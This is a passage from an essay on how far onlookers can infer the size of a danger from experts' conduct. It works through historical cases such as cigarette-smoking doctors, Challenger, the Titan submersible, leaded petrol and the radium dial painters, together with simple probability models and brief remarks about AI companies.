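Self-preservation only slightly restores the inference from experts' behaviour to the size of the danger. A selfish leader with complete control would stop if she thought the danger was above 20%, so if she continues, she doesn't expect near-certain disaster. That is useful to know, but it is far from showing that the danger is small. If she had four rivals who would carry on regardless, she wouldn't stop even if she thought the danger was 80%.

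A very modest concern for other people restores much more. People who say that the experts "don't want to die either" are therefore relying on the weaker motive. To rely on the stronger one, an onlooker has to know that the leader cares about strangers, that she weighs risks in this way, and what she thinks the project will do for them. If she expects success to make everyone's life a quarter better, and she could end the hazard alone, the largest danger she would accept goes back up to 20%. A collider's director could not easily justify a large risk on those grounds, because a collider offers the public no benefit of that size, but promoters who expect their technology to cure diseases and end poverty could.

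## When the experts are wrong together

A leader who would stop at once if she thought the danger was large can still be wrong about how large it is. The neighbour's fourth premise was that experts' beliefs match the facts, but whole professions have sometimes sincerely believed the same false thing. Their members then have nothing to hide, so an onlooker who studies their conduct closely will only become more confident that the false belief is true.

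### Believing what is comfortable

A motivated belief is one that a person holds partly because it is comfortable or profitable to hold. The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens modelled such beliefs in *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982). Cognitive dissonance is psychologists' term for the discomfort of holding ideas that clash, such as "I am sensible" and "I took a job that may maim me". Their model runs as follows:

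1. A worker takes a dangerous job because it pays more, and at first she knows the risk.
2. Fear makes the work unpleasant, and she has some control over what she believes.
3. She persuades herself that the job is safe, gains peace of mind, and keeps the belief.
4. Protective equipment later goes on sale at a price well worth paying. She doesn't buy it, because she no longer thinks she needs it.

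Suppose the job has a 1% yearly chance of an injury that would cost her $100,000, an expected loss of $1,000. In her second year she can buy a guard that removes the risk for $600. If she believes the true odds, she buys it and gains $400. But believing them also costs her $800 in fear during the first year, when no guard is available. She could instead believe the risk is 0.6%, just high enough to make the guard seem worth buying. If fear is proportional to the risk she perceives, this would still cost her $480 to gain $400. She does best to believe the job is safe and go without the guard. A law that made the guard compulsory would leave her $400 better off, and Akerlof and Dickens used their model to argue that safety laws can help workers in this way.

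An onlooker would see a worker who stays, sincerely says the job is safe and doesn't bother with protection. Reasenberg, the seismologist, also stayed, but took precautions that revealed a worry. The worker's lack of precautions is misleading, as is the decision to stay, because both come from the same comfortable belief that the job is safe.

The worker has an incentive to face the facts because she can then protect herself. If the guard cost only $100, believing the risk was 0.1% would be enough to make her buy it, the fear would cost her $80, and she would gain $900. An engineer who can neither escape nor reduce a shared hazard gets only the fear from facing the facts. Motivated belief should therefore be most tempting when the hazard is shared, which is also when staying reveals least about what a person believes.

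The model makes the strong assumption that the worker understands the risk well enough to work out that she would be happier not understanding it. Real workers don't simply deny danger either, since the chemical workers responded to Viscusi and O'Connor's hazard labels. The wish to feel safe probably leads people to underestimate familiar dangers more often than to ignore them completely. It can distort their estimates more when a danger is rare and nothing has yet gone wrong.

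### Bankers who bought at the top

House prices in twenty large American metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Banks had helped drive the boom by securitising mortgages, which means bundling home loans and selling investors the right to the repayments. After the crash, many people thought the bankers must have known it was coming.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested whether people working in mortgage securitisation expected a crash by looking at what they did with their own homes. A home is a large part of most households' wealth, and bonuses don't reward people for buying one at a bad time, so a banker who expected a crash had a strong reason to sell, or at least not to buy more. The researchers drew 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in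 early 2006, and traced each person's purchases and sales through public records.

They used two comparison groups, also of 400 people each. One group was analysts who covered large companies outside housebuilding. These analysts worked for similar financial firms and also earned more during the boom, but had no special knowledge of housing. The other group was lawyers who did not practise property law, matched to the managers by age and location. The table gives the figures for 2005, near the top of the market.

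| Per 100 homeowners in 2005 | Securitisation managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of a home without replacing it | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Purchases of a second or more expensive home | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |

After adjustment for age and for owning several homes, the managers made 6.8 more purchases of this kind per 100 homeowners than the analysts, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The gap with the lawyers was less certain. In Southern California, where the boom and bust were more extreme than in New York, the managers were even more aggressive relative to the analysts. All three groups would have done better over the decade by keeping the homes they owned in 2000, and the managers' trading cost them 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' did.

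Cheng and colleagues checked several ways in which a manager might have bought a house while expecting a crash. The managers did not borrow a larger share of the price, which would have shifted the risk to the lender. They showed little extra preference for states where a lender can't pursue a defaulting borrower's other assets. They also did not buy more cautiously relative to their incomes, as people would if they knew their bonuses wouldn't last, although the income data are noisy. The study had no data on the managers' other investments, so some may have bet against housing elsewhere. It also can't isolate their opinion of subprime loans, the riskiest mortgages, because they were not subprime borrowers.

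This is excellent evidence of what the managers believed, by most of the standards that made the pharmacists' purchases informative. The managers were spending their own money, had no obvious audience, and could easily have gone without a second home. Someone who saw these records in 2005 could have correctly inferred that the managers weren't expecting a crash, but would have been wrong to infer that no crash was coming.

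They lacked experience of the outcome. Someone who prices mortgages learns every month how many borrowers have missed a payment, but has few chances to learn what happens when house prices fall across the whole country. Cheng and colleagues cite anecdotes that prominent traders did not believe prices could fall everywhere at once. They also accept that even a perfectly rational reading of the available information might not have revealed the bubble, so the mistake need not have come from motivated reasoning. Still, within the securitisation group, people who issued mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than people who invested in those securities, as we would expect if selling a product makes it easier to believe in.

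In a preliminary version of the paper, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the securitisation managers did. If that result is right, an onlooker could have found a better-informed opinion about house prices just outside the industry.

### Doctors and cigarettes

In the 1930s and 1940s most American doctors smoked, and cigarette companies saw that the public would take this as a sign of safety. In 1946 R.J. Reynolds launched the slogan "More doctors smoke Camels than any other cigarette". It used the slogan for six years, in advertisements claiming that independent research organisations had surveyed 113,597 doctors. Gardner and Brandt (2006), in *The Doctors' Choice Is America's Choice*, found that the company's own advertising agency conducted the surveys, and that most of the doctors had apparently just received free cartons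 of Camels. Brandt's later book, in a passage reproduced by UNC Libraries, describes staff handing out free packs at medical conventions before pollsters asked doctors which brand they were carrying. However, *The “More Doctors Smoke Camels” Campaign*, from CSTS, a tobacco research centre at the University of Alabama, says it is not known whether doctors had received free samples just before the survey.

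Reynolds executives told the agency that the advertisements must not suggest that doctors recommended Camels or that Camels were good for anyone's health. They could leave readers to infer that. A rival, Philip Morris, went further and came close to staging the evidence that patients saw. According to a 1936 profile in Fortune magazine, it courted doctors partly so that their smoking would set an example for "impressionable patients".

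But most doctors would have smoked without any encouragement, and they sincerely thought it was safe enough. Gardner and Brandt explain that doctors judged the harm patient by patient. Some patients smoked for decades without trouble, so doctors advised cutting down only when symptoms appeared. A doctor can't see from one practice that a habit multiplies the risk of a disease that appears decades later. That requires counting cases across a large population. Two German studies did this in 1939 and 1943 and found that most lung cancer patients smoked, but, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, English-language researchers seldom cited them until much later. Doctors also had reasons to be comfortable with their belief, since many of them enjoyed cigarettes and their journals earned money from tobacco advertising.

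In 1950 researchers in the United States and Britain published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. In October 1951 the British pair, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, sent a questionnaire about smoking to all 59,600 registered British doctors, and about 41,000 replied, according to CTSU, the Oxford unit that hosts the study. Researchers then spent fifty years following the men who had replied.

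Smoking among doctors then fell in both the United States and Britain. The table combines Gardner and Brandt's figures for Massachusetts with British figures from two reports on the doctors' study, *Mortality in relation to smoking* and *Tobacco smoking and the risk of Parkinson disease*.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts doctors who smoked regularly | nearly 52% (1954) | 39% (1959) |
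| Massachusetts doctors who smoked a pack or more a day | over 30% (1954) | 18% (1959) |
| British male doctors' average cigarettes per day | 9.1 (1951) | 3.6 (1971) |
| British male doctors aged 65–69 who smoked | 67% (1951) | 8% (1998) |

A fall like this could happen partly because heavy smokers die and drop out of the count. Such deaths explain at most a small part of the British decline between 1951 and 1971, because the doctors who answered the last questionnaire had averaged 8.7 cigarettes a day at the start.

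Cancer Research UK's *50 year tobacco study shows smokers lose a decade of life* (2004) reports that, among doctors of the generation that faced conscription from 1939 onwards, smoking killed two-thirds of those who continued to smoke cigarettes. Their risk was unusually high because the armed forces supplied conscripts with cheap cigarettes, which got them addicted early.

The change in doctors' smoking was much better evidence of the danger than its level. In the 1940s doctors smoked for the same reasons as everyone else, and Reynolds's own advertisements told readers that doctors smoked for pleasure "just like the rest of us". Most doctors smoked even though cigarettes were deadly, as they would have if cigarettes were harmless. Between 1954 and 1959 the pleasure and the addiction stayed much the same, but doctors had new information. Those who stopped had to overcome an addiction, so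 they must have had a strong reason.

Suppose, for illustration, that an onlooker gives a 20% chance that cigarettes are very dangerous. She thinks there is a 90% chance that most doctors would smoke if cigarettes were safe, and an 80% chance if they were dangerous in a way that takes decades to notice. Seeing that most doctors smoke then lowers her estimate only to 18%. Suppose she also thinks there is a 5% chance that doctors' smoking would fall by a quarter in five years if cigarettes were safe, and a 30% chance if they were dangerous. Seeing that fall would raise her original 20% estimate to 60%. Yet if she looked only at the level in 1959, she would find that about four doctors in ten still smoked, and might feel reassured.

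The level of smoking among physicians is also harder to measure. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* (Smith, 2008) gives a rate of 35% for Massachusetts in 1954, well below Gardner and Brandt's figure. Smith attributes such discrepancies to surveys that defined "smoker" differently and often grouped pipes and cigars with cigarettes. His review of 57 studies still found a clear and consistent decline over 35 years.

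People who had read the 1950 research needed the doctors' example less, because doctors were largely responding to the same research. The example was more useful to everyone else, because it showed that people trained to read such studies found them convincing enough to give up cigarettes.

### Twenty-four safe flights

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated, and in an appendix to its report he compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. They ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and managers at NASA, the American space agency, gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000 NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

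The record of other rockets should have made the managers doubt their figure. Feynman cited a range safety officer's count of nearly 2,900 earlier flights, of which 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. He thought special care might reduce the failure rate to below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. In 2011 NASA's safety analysts used what they had since learned to put the risk of the early flights at about 1 in 10, which would mean that even the engineers had been too optimistic.

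Challenger was the 25th flight, and all 24 before it had returned safely. The table shows how little those 24 could settle.

| Chance of losing a shuttle on each flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of at least one loss in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.025% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 22% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 93% |

The 24 safe flights were only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate of the risk as under the engineers'. The single loss that followed was 1,000 times as likely if the engineers were right. An onlooker who had judged the shuttle's safety by NASA's continued willingness to fly it would therefore have received most of her evidence on the morning of the loss.

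The cause was a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in a joint of one of the booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged such seals on several earlier flights. On one flight, the gas had eaten a third of the way to a seal's centre. A ring in a test had failed only when cut all the way to the centre, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not expected the seals to burn at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

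The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying how NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle's booster seals, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers found erosion they hadn't expected, analysed it, and concluded that the seals could tolerate it. When the shuttle flew again and returned safely, that amount of damage became normal, and only worse damage would cause alarm. Vaughan found that people followed NASA's procedures and believed the risk was acceptable, and she rejects the popular view that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

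Her account complicates Feynman's contrast between realistic engineers and deluded managers, because engineers had helped accept the erosion at each step. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, did recommend waiting for warmer weather, but their managers overruled them. By then the engineers had to argue against years of flight reviews that had found the seals acceptable, some based on their own analyses.

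Normalisation of deviance also makes the conduct of long-serving experts harder to interpret. If each safe result makes people tolerate a little more deviation, they will look increasingly relaxed as the margin of safety shrinks. The same can happen to people who work daily with any system, including an AI model, whose faults have so far done little damage.

### The man who went down with Titan

Experts can misjudge a danger even when their own lives are at risk. NASA's managers were not aboard Challenger, but Stockton Rush was piloting his company's submersible, Titan, when it imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people on board. Rush ran OceanGate, which had built Titan with a carbon-fibre hull and used it to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic.

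Most of the earlier reasons to distrust a person's conduct don't apply to Rush. The hazard was local, since he could have avoided it by staying on the ship. He was fully exposed to it, and a salary is a poor reason to accept near-certain death. A passenger who saw him climb in could safely infer that he expected to come back, but his expectation was weak evidence that the hull was strong enough.

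The US Coast Guard's report of August 2025 shows how that link failed. It concluded that the disaster was preventable and blamed OceanGate's inadequate process for designing, certifying, maintaining and inspecting Titan. No independent body had certified the vessel. After a dive in 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang, and readings from the hull sensors changed afterwards. The report says OceanGate should have investigated, but the company kept diving the next year. It had also fired its director of marine operations in 2018 after he reported safety concerns, and the Coast Guard found that the threat of being fired discouraged other employees from speaking up.

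Rush had thus weakened several of the processes that might have changed his mind. He would have been about as confident whether the hull was sound or failing, so his confidence was weak evidence of the hull's condition, even though he staked his life on it. A passenger would have learned more by asking who had inspected the vessel and what had happened to its critics.

An owner's presence aboard his vessel is still some evidence of safety, because it rules out the fraud of selling tickets for a vessel he would never enter himself. But someone who wants to know if a vessel is safe usually has more to fear from an owner's honest mistakes than from fraud.

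### A thousand people who copied two

So far each group's mistake has come from weak feedback, comfortable beliefs or both, but people can also go wrong together by sensibly learning from one another. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a theory of information cascades, in which people copy those before them, so many identical choices end up resting on very little private information.

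Imagine engineers who decide one after another whether to work at a new plant. Each has private evidence about the danger that is right 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier engineers chose but not why. They start with even odds that the danger is small, and an engineer who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes by her own. The decisions might run like this:

1. Ivy's evidence says the danger is small. She joins.
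2. Jack infers what Ivy's evidence said. His own agrees, and he joins.
3. Kim's evidence says the danger is large. But she can infer two pieces of evidence on the other side, so she joins too.
4. Leo realises that Kim would have joined whatever her evidence said, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as Kim was, and he joins.

Everyone after Leo reasons the same way. A thousand engineers end up at the plant, and 998 of them would have joined regardless of their own evidence. Each engineer has made the best use of the information she had.

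The chance that the first two engineers both get reassuring evidence is 49% (0.7²) if the danger is small and 9% (0.3²) if it is large. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 5.4, however many engineers follow. An onlooker who began with a 20% chance of a large danger should lower it only to about 4%. If she treated the thousand engineers' judgements as independent, she would conclude that a large danger was practically impossible. In this model the engineers settle on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, whereas a majority vote of a thousand independent judgements would almost never be wrong.

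Cascades are also fragile. Suppose someone publishes a test result that points to a large danger and is only as reliable as one engineer's private evidence. The next engineer with worrying evidence of her own now has two pieces of evidence on each side, so she follows her own and declines. One modest result has broken a consensus of a thousand people because the consensus rested on so little evidence. When a profession's confidence collapses soon after a single piece of news, that is a sign that its members may have been relying on each other.

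Real experts share more than the experts in the model do. Engineers publish and argue about their reasons, and if Kim had told Leo about her evidence, the cascade would have been less likely to last. The model fits better in a workplace where people keep their doubts to themselves, as employees had reason to do at OceanGate, because colleagues then see only that everyone still comes to work.

Experts who never copy each other can also make the same mistake because they learned from the same textbooks or use the same data. Statisticians measure this by the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. If the correlation between any two experts is 0.2, the average of a thousand estimates is only about as accurate as the average of five independent ones (1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.2)), and adding another thousand experts would barely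 improve it. The securitisation managers came from 176 different firms, but they worked in the same market and lived through the same boom.

### Better informed, on average

There is a good deal of truth in the objection that experts are still better informed than outsiders on average, and that picking out famous mistakes is unfair. Smith notes that doctors tend to give up smoking earlier than the general population. American cigarette sales dipped by only about 6% in 1954 before rising again, while smoking among Massachusetts doctors fell by a quarter in five years. NASA's engineers were closer to the truth than its managers, and an outsider who had guessed the risk from the televised launches would probably have done no better than the managers. In the housing boom, the analysts and lawyers bought less, but they had no special insight either.

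The reply is a good reason not to replace experts' opinions with our own, but we still need to know how far to trust them when they all agree. That depends on the chance of a shared mistake, which is the chance that the whole field would be calm even if the hazard were large. If it is 10%, unanimous calm can never be more than ten times as likely under a small hazard as under a large one, no matter how many experts there are.

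| Chance of a shared mistake if the hazard is large | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Lowest chance of a large hazard, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.25% |
| 10% | 10 | 2.4% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 7% |
| 50% | 2 | 11% |

Even in the bottom row, the experts' calm nearly halves the estimate, so it would be foolish to ignore their calm. An 11% chance may be low enough to accept for an ordinary hazard, but even 2.4% would be alarming for one that could kill millions. Only better evidence about the hazard itself could lower that figure further.

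An onlooker can choose a row by asking how people in the field would find out if they were wrong, and how soon. Pharmacists would quickly learn that a common painkiller didn't work, because customers would complain. Doctors in the 1940s had no such warning about cigarettes until researchers compared thousands of smokers with non-smokers. Within a field, the onlooker should look for people who know the hazard closely but would lose little by admitting that it is large. Investors in mortgage securities fit this description better than the issuers did, although most of them didn't see the crash coming either.

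## Conduct that is staged or hidden

Experts who judge a danger correctly can still mislead an onlooker, because they decide how much of their conduct the onlooker sees. Economists use the term "information asymmetry" when one party knows something relevant that the other does not. The expert has two such advantages, knowing more than the onlooker about both the hazard and how the expert behaves when nobody is watching.

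Suppose ten people work at a plant, and each has a 90% chance of working without special protection if the hazard is small and a 50% chance if it is large. If a visitor picks one worker at random and finds him unprotected, the likelihood ratio is 1.8 in favour of a small hazard. Now suppose the manager wants to reassure the visitor and chooses which worker she sees. Even if the hazard is large, the manager will fail to find an unprotected worker only about once in a thousand times (0.5¹⁰), so the ratio falls to 1.001. The visitor learns almost nothing about the hazard, even though the worker she sees really is unprotected.

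### A minute with tetraethyl lead

In October 1924 workers at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, began to go violently insane, and some died. They had been making tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive that stopped engines from knocking. On 30 October Thomas Midgley, who had helped to invent it at General Motors, faced reporters in New York. *The Ethyl conflict & the media* (Kovarik, 1994) reconstructs the scene from newspaper reports. Midgley poured a clear liquid over his hands, wiped them with a handkerchief, and held a bottle under his nose for more than a minute. He insisted that a short exposure to the fumes could not harm anyone the way the workers had been harmed.

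He told the reporters that doctors had kept more than 50 General Motors workers under observation for lead poisoning, but not that he had been one of them. CNN (2024) reports that he wrote in a January 1923 letter that he had a touch of lead poisoning, and the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?* reports that he spent months recovering in Florida. He had also warned fellow chemists that dipping a finger in the additive caused insomnia and loss of appetite. Kovarik suspects that the liquid he washed his hands in was harmless glycerine rather than the additive.

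Even if the liquid was genuine, the demonstration had little to do with either hazard in dispute. The refinery workers breathed heavy fumes throughout their shifts, and one minute is about 1/144,000 of the working time in a year of 300 eight-hour shifts. The hazard to the public was even slower to take effect. Yandell Henderson, a Yale expert on gas poisoning, argued that people would breathe fine lead dust from car exhausts every day and develop chronic poisoning on a large scale. Midgley could get through a minute of exposure whether or not Henderson was right, so the likelihood ratio of his doing so was close to 1.

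He repeated the performance in Ohio the following May, this time with what The World's *Says Best Proof of Ethyl Gas Lies in Record of Use* (1925) called pure tetraethyl. He told the reporter that he was taking no chance, and would take none if he did it every day, though the BBC places these words at the 1924 press conference. In the same interview he said that the company fired any worker who spilled tetraethyl on himself, and that it had not tested what exhaust fumes might do in the streets. The firing policy is much better evidence about skin contact than the hand-washing, since a company has little reason to fire people for spilling something harmless.

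Two weeks later The World described experiments at Columbia University that came closer to the question. Frederick Flinn, who ran them, tested repeated exposure, mostly to the diluted fuel that drivers bought. He exposed two dozen rats to its vapour for between 56 and more than 220 hours, and all of them died. The experiments did not settle how much lead a pedestrian would absorb, and in January 1926 the US Public Health Service found "no good reason" to prohibit leaded petrol.

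Some insiders had behaved differently from Midgley. At Bayway, workers held mock funerals for colleagues who volunteered for the better-paid jobs with the additive. Engineers from the chemical company du Pont visited the plant a month before the deaths and found its equipment shocking. They protested, but Standard Oil ignored them. Reporters discovered the mock funerals at once, but the engineers' reaction emerged only in later documents.

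### A minister's burger

In 1990 John Gummer, the British agriculture minister, pressed a hot burger on his young daughter in front of photographers at an agricultural fair. Cattle were dying of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, and he wanted to show that beef was safe. He later told the public inquiry into BSE that his personal test for such decisions was whether he would be entirely happy for his own children to eat the food (*Gummer unrepentant on feeding daughter a hamburger*, The Independent).

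He may well have meant it, but a single burger is a poor test, because the question was what years of eating beef would do to a whole country. Suppose that someone who ate a thousand burgers over ten years had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal brain disease, and that each burger added equally to the risk. One burger would carry a 1 in 10 million chance. If a life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $1, which a minister could accept for a useful photograph even if he knew the odds. If 57 million people each ate a thousand burgers, the same risk would kill 5,700 of them.

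The timing made the burger still less informative. The government had banned cattle offal from human food in November 1989, because the parts the ban covered were the most infectious. A burger eaten in 1990 could not reassure people about what they had eaten before the ban. The girl's good health a week or a year later could not reassure them either, since doctors did not recognise the first human cases until three years after her father had left the ministry.

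Gummer's confidence also came from what other people told him. Asked whether he would have brought in the offal ban faster if he had thought the risk serious, he told the inquiry that nobody had put that to him and that "the opposite was put to me". Anyone who could read his officials' advice could therefore learn nothing more about the risk from the photograph.

### What two Boeing employees wrote

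Gummer's family test also came up in a private conversation between two Boeing employees. One asked the other in an instant message whether he would put his family on "a MAX simulator trained aircraft", then said that he wouldn't, and his colleague agreed, according to The Daily Herald. Shepardson (2020), in *'Designed by clowns'*, dates the exchange to 8 February 2018, when Boeing's 737 MAX was already flying and eight months before the first of its two fatal crashes. Boeing released the exchange in January 2020 among more than 100 pages of internal messages.

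The two employees were discussing the state of the flight simulators, and the question seems to concern an aircraft whose pilots had trained on them. People often retell the exchange more broadly, as Boeing employees refusing to put their families on the 737 MAX. A Boeing official quoted in BusinessLIVE's *E-mails reveal Boeing employees knew about 737 Max problems* (2020) said that a small number of employees wrote the messages, mainly technical pilots and people preparing the simulators. They were better placed to judge the training than the rest of the aeroplane. Fortune (2020) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, said it found no safety risk in the messages that it had not already identified.

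The exchange still deserves more weight than a press conference, because neither man had an audience to reassure or anything obvious to gain by alarming the other. The question of training was also still unresolved, because Boeing had opposed compulsory simulator sessions for MAX pilots until days before it released the messages.

But a private remark doesn't show how someone would act. Neither employee had to turn down a flight, and people exaggerate when they complain to colleagues. The published remarks are also a biased sample, because journalists print the worst lines they can find. If 1,000 people work on a safe aircraft and each has a 1 in 200 chance of writing something like this, there is a 99% chance that at least one will. As with experts who leave, an investigator has to count the people who could have written such things and didn't.

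### Tongs in the laboratory

At the US Radium Corporation's factory in Orange, New Jersey, young women painted watch dials with luminous radium paint. Their instructors told them to point the brushes with their lips. Many fell ill, and several died of decayed jaws and failing bone marrow. According to *The radium girls and the press* (Kovarik and Neuzil, 1996), the company's chemists typically worked with lead screens, masks and tongs, while the women's lawyer charged that management had neither protected nor warned the painters. Three Harvard investigators who visited in 1924 found the factory full of radioactive dust and no measures to protect the workers from it, according to *Deadly occupation, forged report* (Harvard School of Public Health, 2013).

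The neglect of the dial painters is well documented, but the evidence that the chemists knew the paint was deadly and kept quiet is weaker. *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters* (Coursey, 2021) explains that by 1919 specialists knew that large amounts of radium could injure people from outside the body. The laboratory handled radium in such amounts, and screens and tongs protect against that danger. The painters handled and swallowed traces of radium, and the harm from this was not obvious at first. The chemists' precautions therefore show that they feared concentrated radium, but not what they believed about the paint.

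The men who knew most about radium also took risks with it. Cecil Drinker, one of the Harvard investigators, noticed serious lesions on the hands of the company's chemist, Edwin Leman, and warned him, but Leman scoffed. He died a year later. Sabin von Sochocky, who had probably invented the paint, later helped a medical examiner measure the radioactivity of the workers' breath. He found that his own breath was more radioactive than theirs, according to Sharpe's *The New Jersey Radium Dial Painters*. He died in 1928. Both men would presumably have been more careful if they had understood what radium does inside the body.

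By 1924 the company had less excuse, because Drinker's report that June recommended changes to protect the workers. Arthur Roeder, the company's president, refused to let him publish it, and the state's labour department received a version that described every girl as in perfect condition. The company also employed Flinn, the Columbia scientist who had tested leaded petrol on rats. He examined Grace Fryer, a former painter whose teeth had fallen out, and told her that her health was as good as his. A second man in the room agreed emphatically, and she later learned that he was a vice president of US Radium. Roeder clearly expected the report to alarm people, even if he had persuaded himself that Drinker was wrong. An onlooker who knew that he was withholding it would have had better evidence of the danger than the tongs provided.

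Instructors at the dial-painting factory sometimes swallowed some of the radium paint to show that it was harmless, according to ORAU, an American consortium of universities. They may have believed it was. An insurance statistician calculated that a painter who finished 250 dials a day and licked her brush fourteen times for each would put it in her mouth 3,500 times daily. Fryer, one of the painters, felt well when she left the factory in 1920, and her teeth began to fall out about two years later. An instructor could therefore swallow a mouthful of paint in front of a new recruit and still look healthy for as long as the recruit stayed in the job.

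### Acts that are expensive to fake

A costly signal is an act that is credible because it would be too burdensome for someone who did not mean it. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard account in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't directly see how able an applicant is. If able people find education easier, there can be a length of study that is worthwhile only for them. Employers can then learn something about an applicant's ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful. A degree that was equally hard for everyone would not separate the able from the rest, however hard it was.

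To apply this to Midgley's demonstration, suppose reassuring the public is worth $50,000 to him and each hand-wash costs him $10 in trouble. Suppose also that he values his life at $10 million and that, if the additive is dangerous, each wash has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing him.

| Demonstration | Cost to him if the additive is harmless | Cost to him if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| One wash | $10 | $1,010 |
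| A wash every working day for a year | $2,500 | about $250,000 |

Midgley would have washed his hands in the additive once whether or not he thought it was harmless, so reporters couldn't learn what he believed by watching him do it. He would have kept it up for a year only if he thought it was harmless. He told The World that he would be taking no chance by washing in it every day, but he could have said that without believing it. When an AI company announces a pause, we can similarly ask whether a company that saw no danger could have made the same announcement without losing much.

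In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* (2009), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains why such displays impress people. Humans learn most of what they know from others, and language makes it easy for people to express beliefs they don't hold. A man might tell his neighbours that a certain mushroom is good to eat even though he thinks it is poisonous. Learners who believed whatever they heard would be easy to exploit. Henrich argues that people therefore evolved to give extra weight to acts that others would be reluctant to perform if they didn't hold the belief, such as eating the mushroom. He calls these acts credibility-enhancing displays and uses them to explain why religions that demand fasting, celibacy or martyrdom can win sincere converts.

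This instinct works well for the mushroom, because the eater takes the same risk that his neighbours are considering, but it works badly for slow poisons. Midgley and the radium instructors gave displays that looked similar, but each took a tiny fraction of the dose in question, and any harm would have appeared long afterwards. Even with mushrooms, a careful learner should wait a day or two, because some deadly species cause no symptoms for many hours.

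Even when a display involves real sacrifice or risk, it shows only that the person is sincere. Martyrs have died for faiths that contradict one another, so they can't all have been right. Stockton Rush could hardly have faked his confidence in Titan, since he dived in it himself, and von Sochocky handled radium for years.

### Jumping with your own parachute

Some organisations make experts share a risk rather than waiting for them to do so voluntarily. The US Army trains its parachute riggers, who pack parachutes, to jump, and expects them to be ready to use any parachute they have packed. Whether such a rule works depends heavily on its details.

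Suppose a packer prepares 500 parachutes a year and jumps with ten of them. Skimping on one saves him time worth $5 and adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will kill whoever uses it. If an officer draws his ten at random after he has packed them all, he has a 2% chance of jumping with any given parachute. If he values his own life at $10 million, skimping on one has an expected cost to him of $200 (2% × 1/1,000 × $10 million), so he packs all 500 carefully.

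If he can choose his ten in advance, he will take care over those and save $2,450 on the other 490. His skimping would then kill about one soldier every two years. Anyone watching would see him jump calmly ten times a year under either rule. The same was true of the plant manager who picked which worker the visitor met.

The draw doesn't have to be frequent. Skimping stops being worthwhile once each parachute has a 1 in 2,000 chance of returning to its packer, who would then jump once every four years at this rate of work. A real packer might ignore a chance that small, so a sensible officer would draw more often.

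The packer must also face the full risk that the soldiers do. If he alone carried an extra reserve parachute that saved him 99 times in 100, skimping would cost him $2 instead of $200, so he would go back to doing it to save $5. The officer should likewise make him jump from the same aircraft and height as everyone else. Gummer's demonstration failed here because one burger is a thousandth of the exposure in the example above.

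The packer also needs some control over the danger. If parachutes fail because of a weakness in the fabric that no packer can detect, making him jump exposes one more person and protects nobody. Such a rule can correct carelessness and dishonesty, but it can do much less about ignorance. Von Sochocky was more heavily exposed than his workers, but this did not protect them, because neither he nor they knew what radium did inside the body. Exposure might have worked better on Roeder in 1924. If he had had to spend his working days at the painters' benches, pointing a brush with his lips, he would have had a strong reason to read Drinker's report closely.

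The rule also means that a packer's jump doesn't show he trusts the parachute, because he would have to jump anyway. The soldiers can trust it because he knew, while packing it, that he might have to use it himself. Anyone judging the arrangement should therefore look at how the officer makes the draw and pay little attention to how relaxed the packer seems in the aircraft.

When the person in charge already shares a hazard, rules that force him to be exposed to it add nothing. An organisation that wants him to take more care has to penalise him in some other way, such as by withholding pay when an inspector finds that he skipped a test.

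## People who warn but do not act on the warning

Onlookers also use experts' conduct to dismiss experts who say openly that they are alarmed. A critic who thinks they exaggerate may argue:

1. The expert says that the danger is great.
2. She does not live as if it were.
3. So she does not believe what she says.
4. So the danger is small.

*Use of aviation by climate change researchers* (Whitmarsh, Capstick and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work on how travellers justify their own flights. Many point out that prominent figures have not cut theirs, and take this as a sign that climate change isn't serious enough to require flying less.

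### Losing a witness

Line 3 is an accusation that the expert is insincere, while line 4 is a claim about the world. To see how much they differ, suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 20% chance that a hazard is large. He hears a warning from an expert who misjudges such hazards one time in ten, so a sincere warning from her is nine times as likely if the hazard is large as if it is small. He then learns that she does not act on her own warning.

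| What he concludes from her conduct | Chance that the hazard is large |
|---|---|
| She means the warning | 69% |
| She would have given it whatever she believed | 20% |
| She privately thinks the hazard is small | 2.7% |

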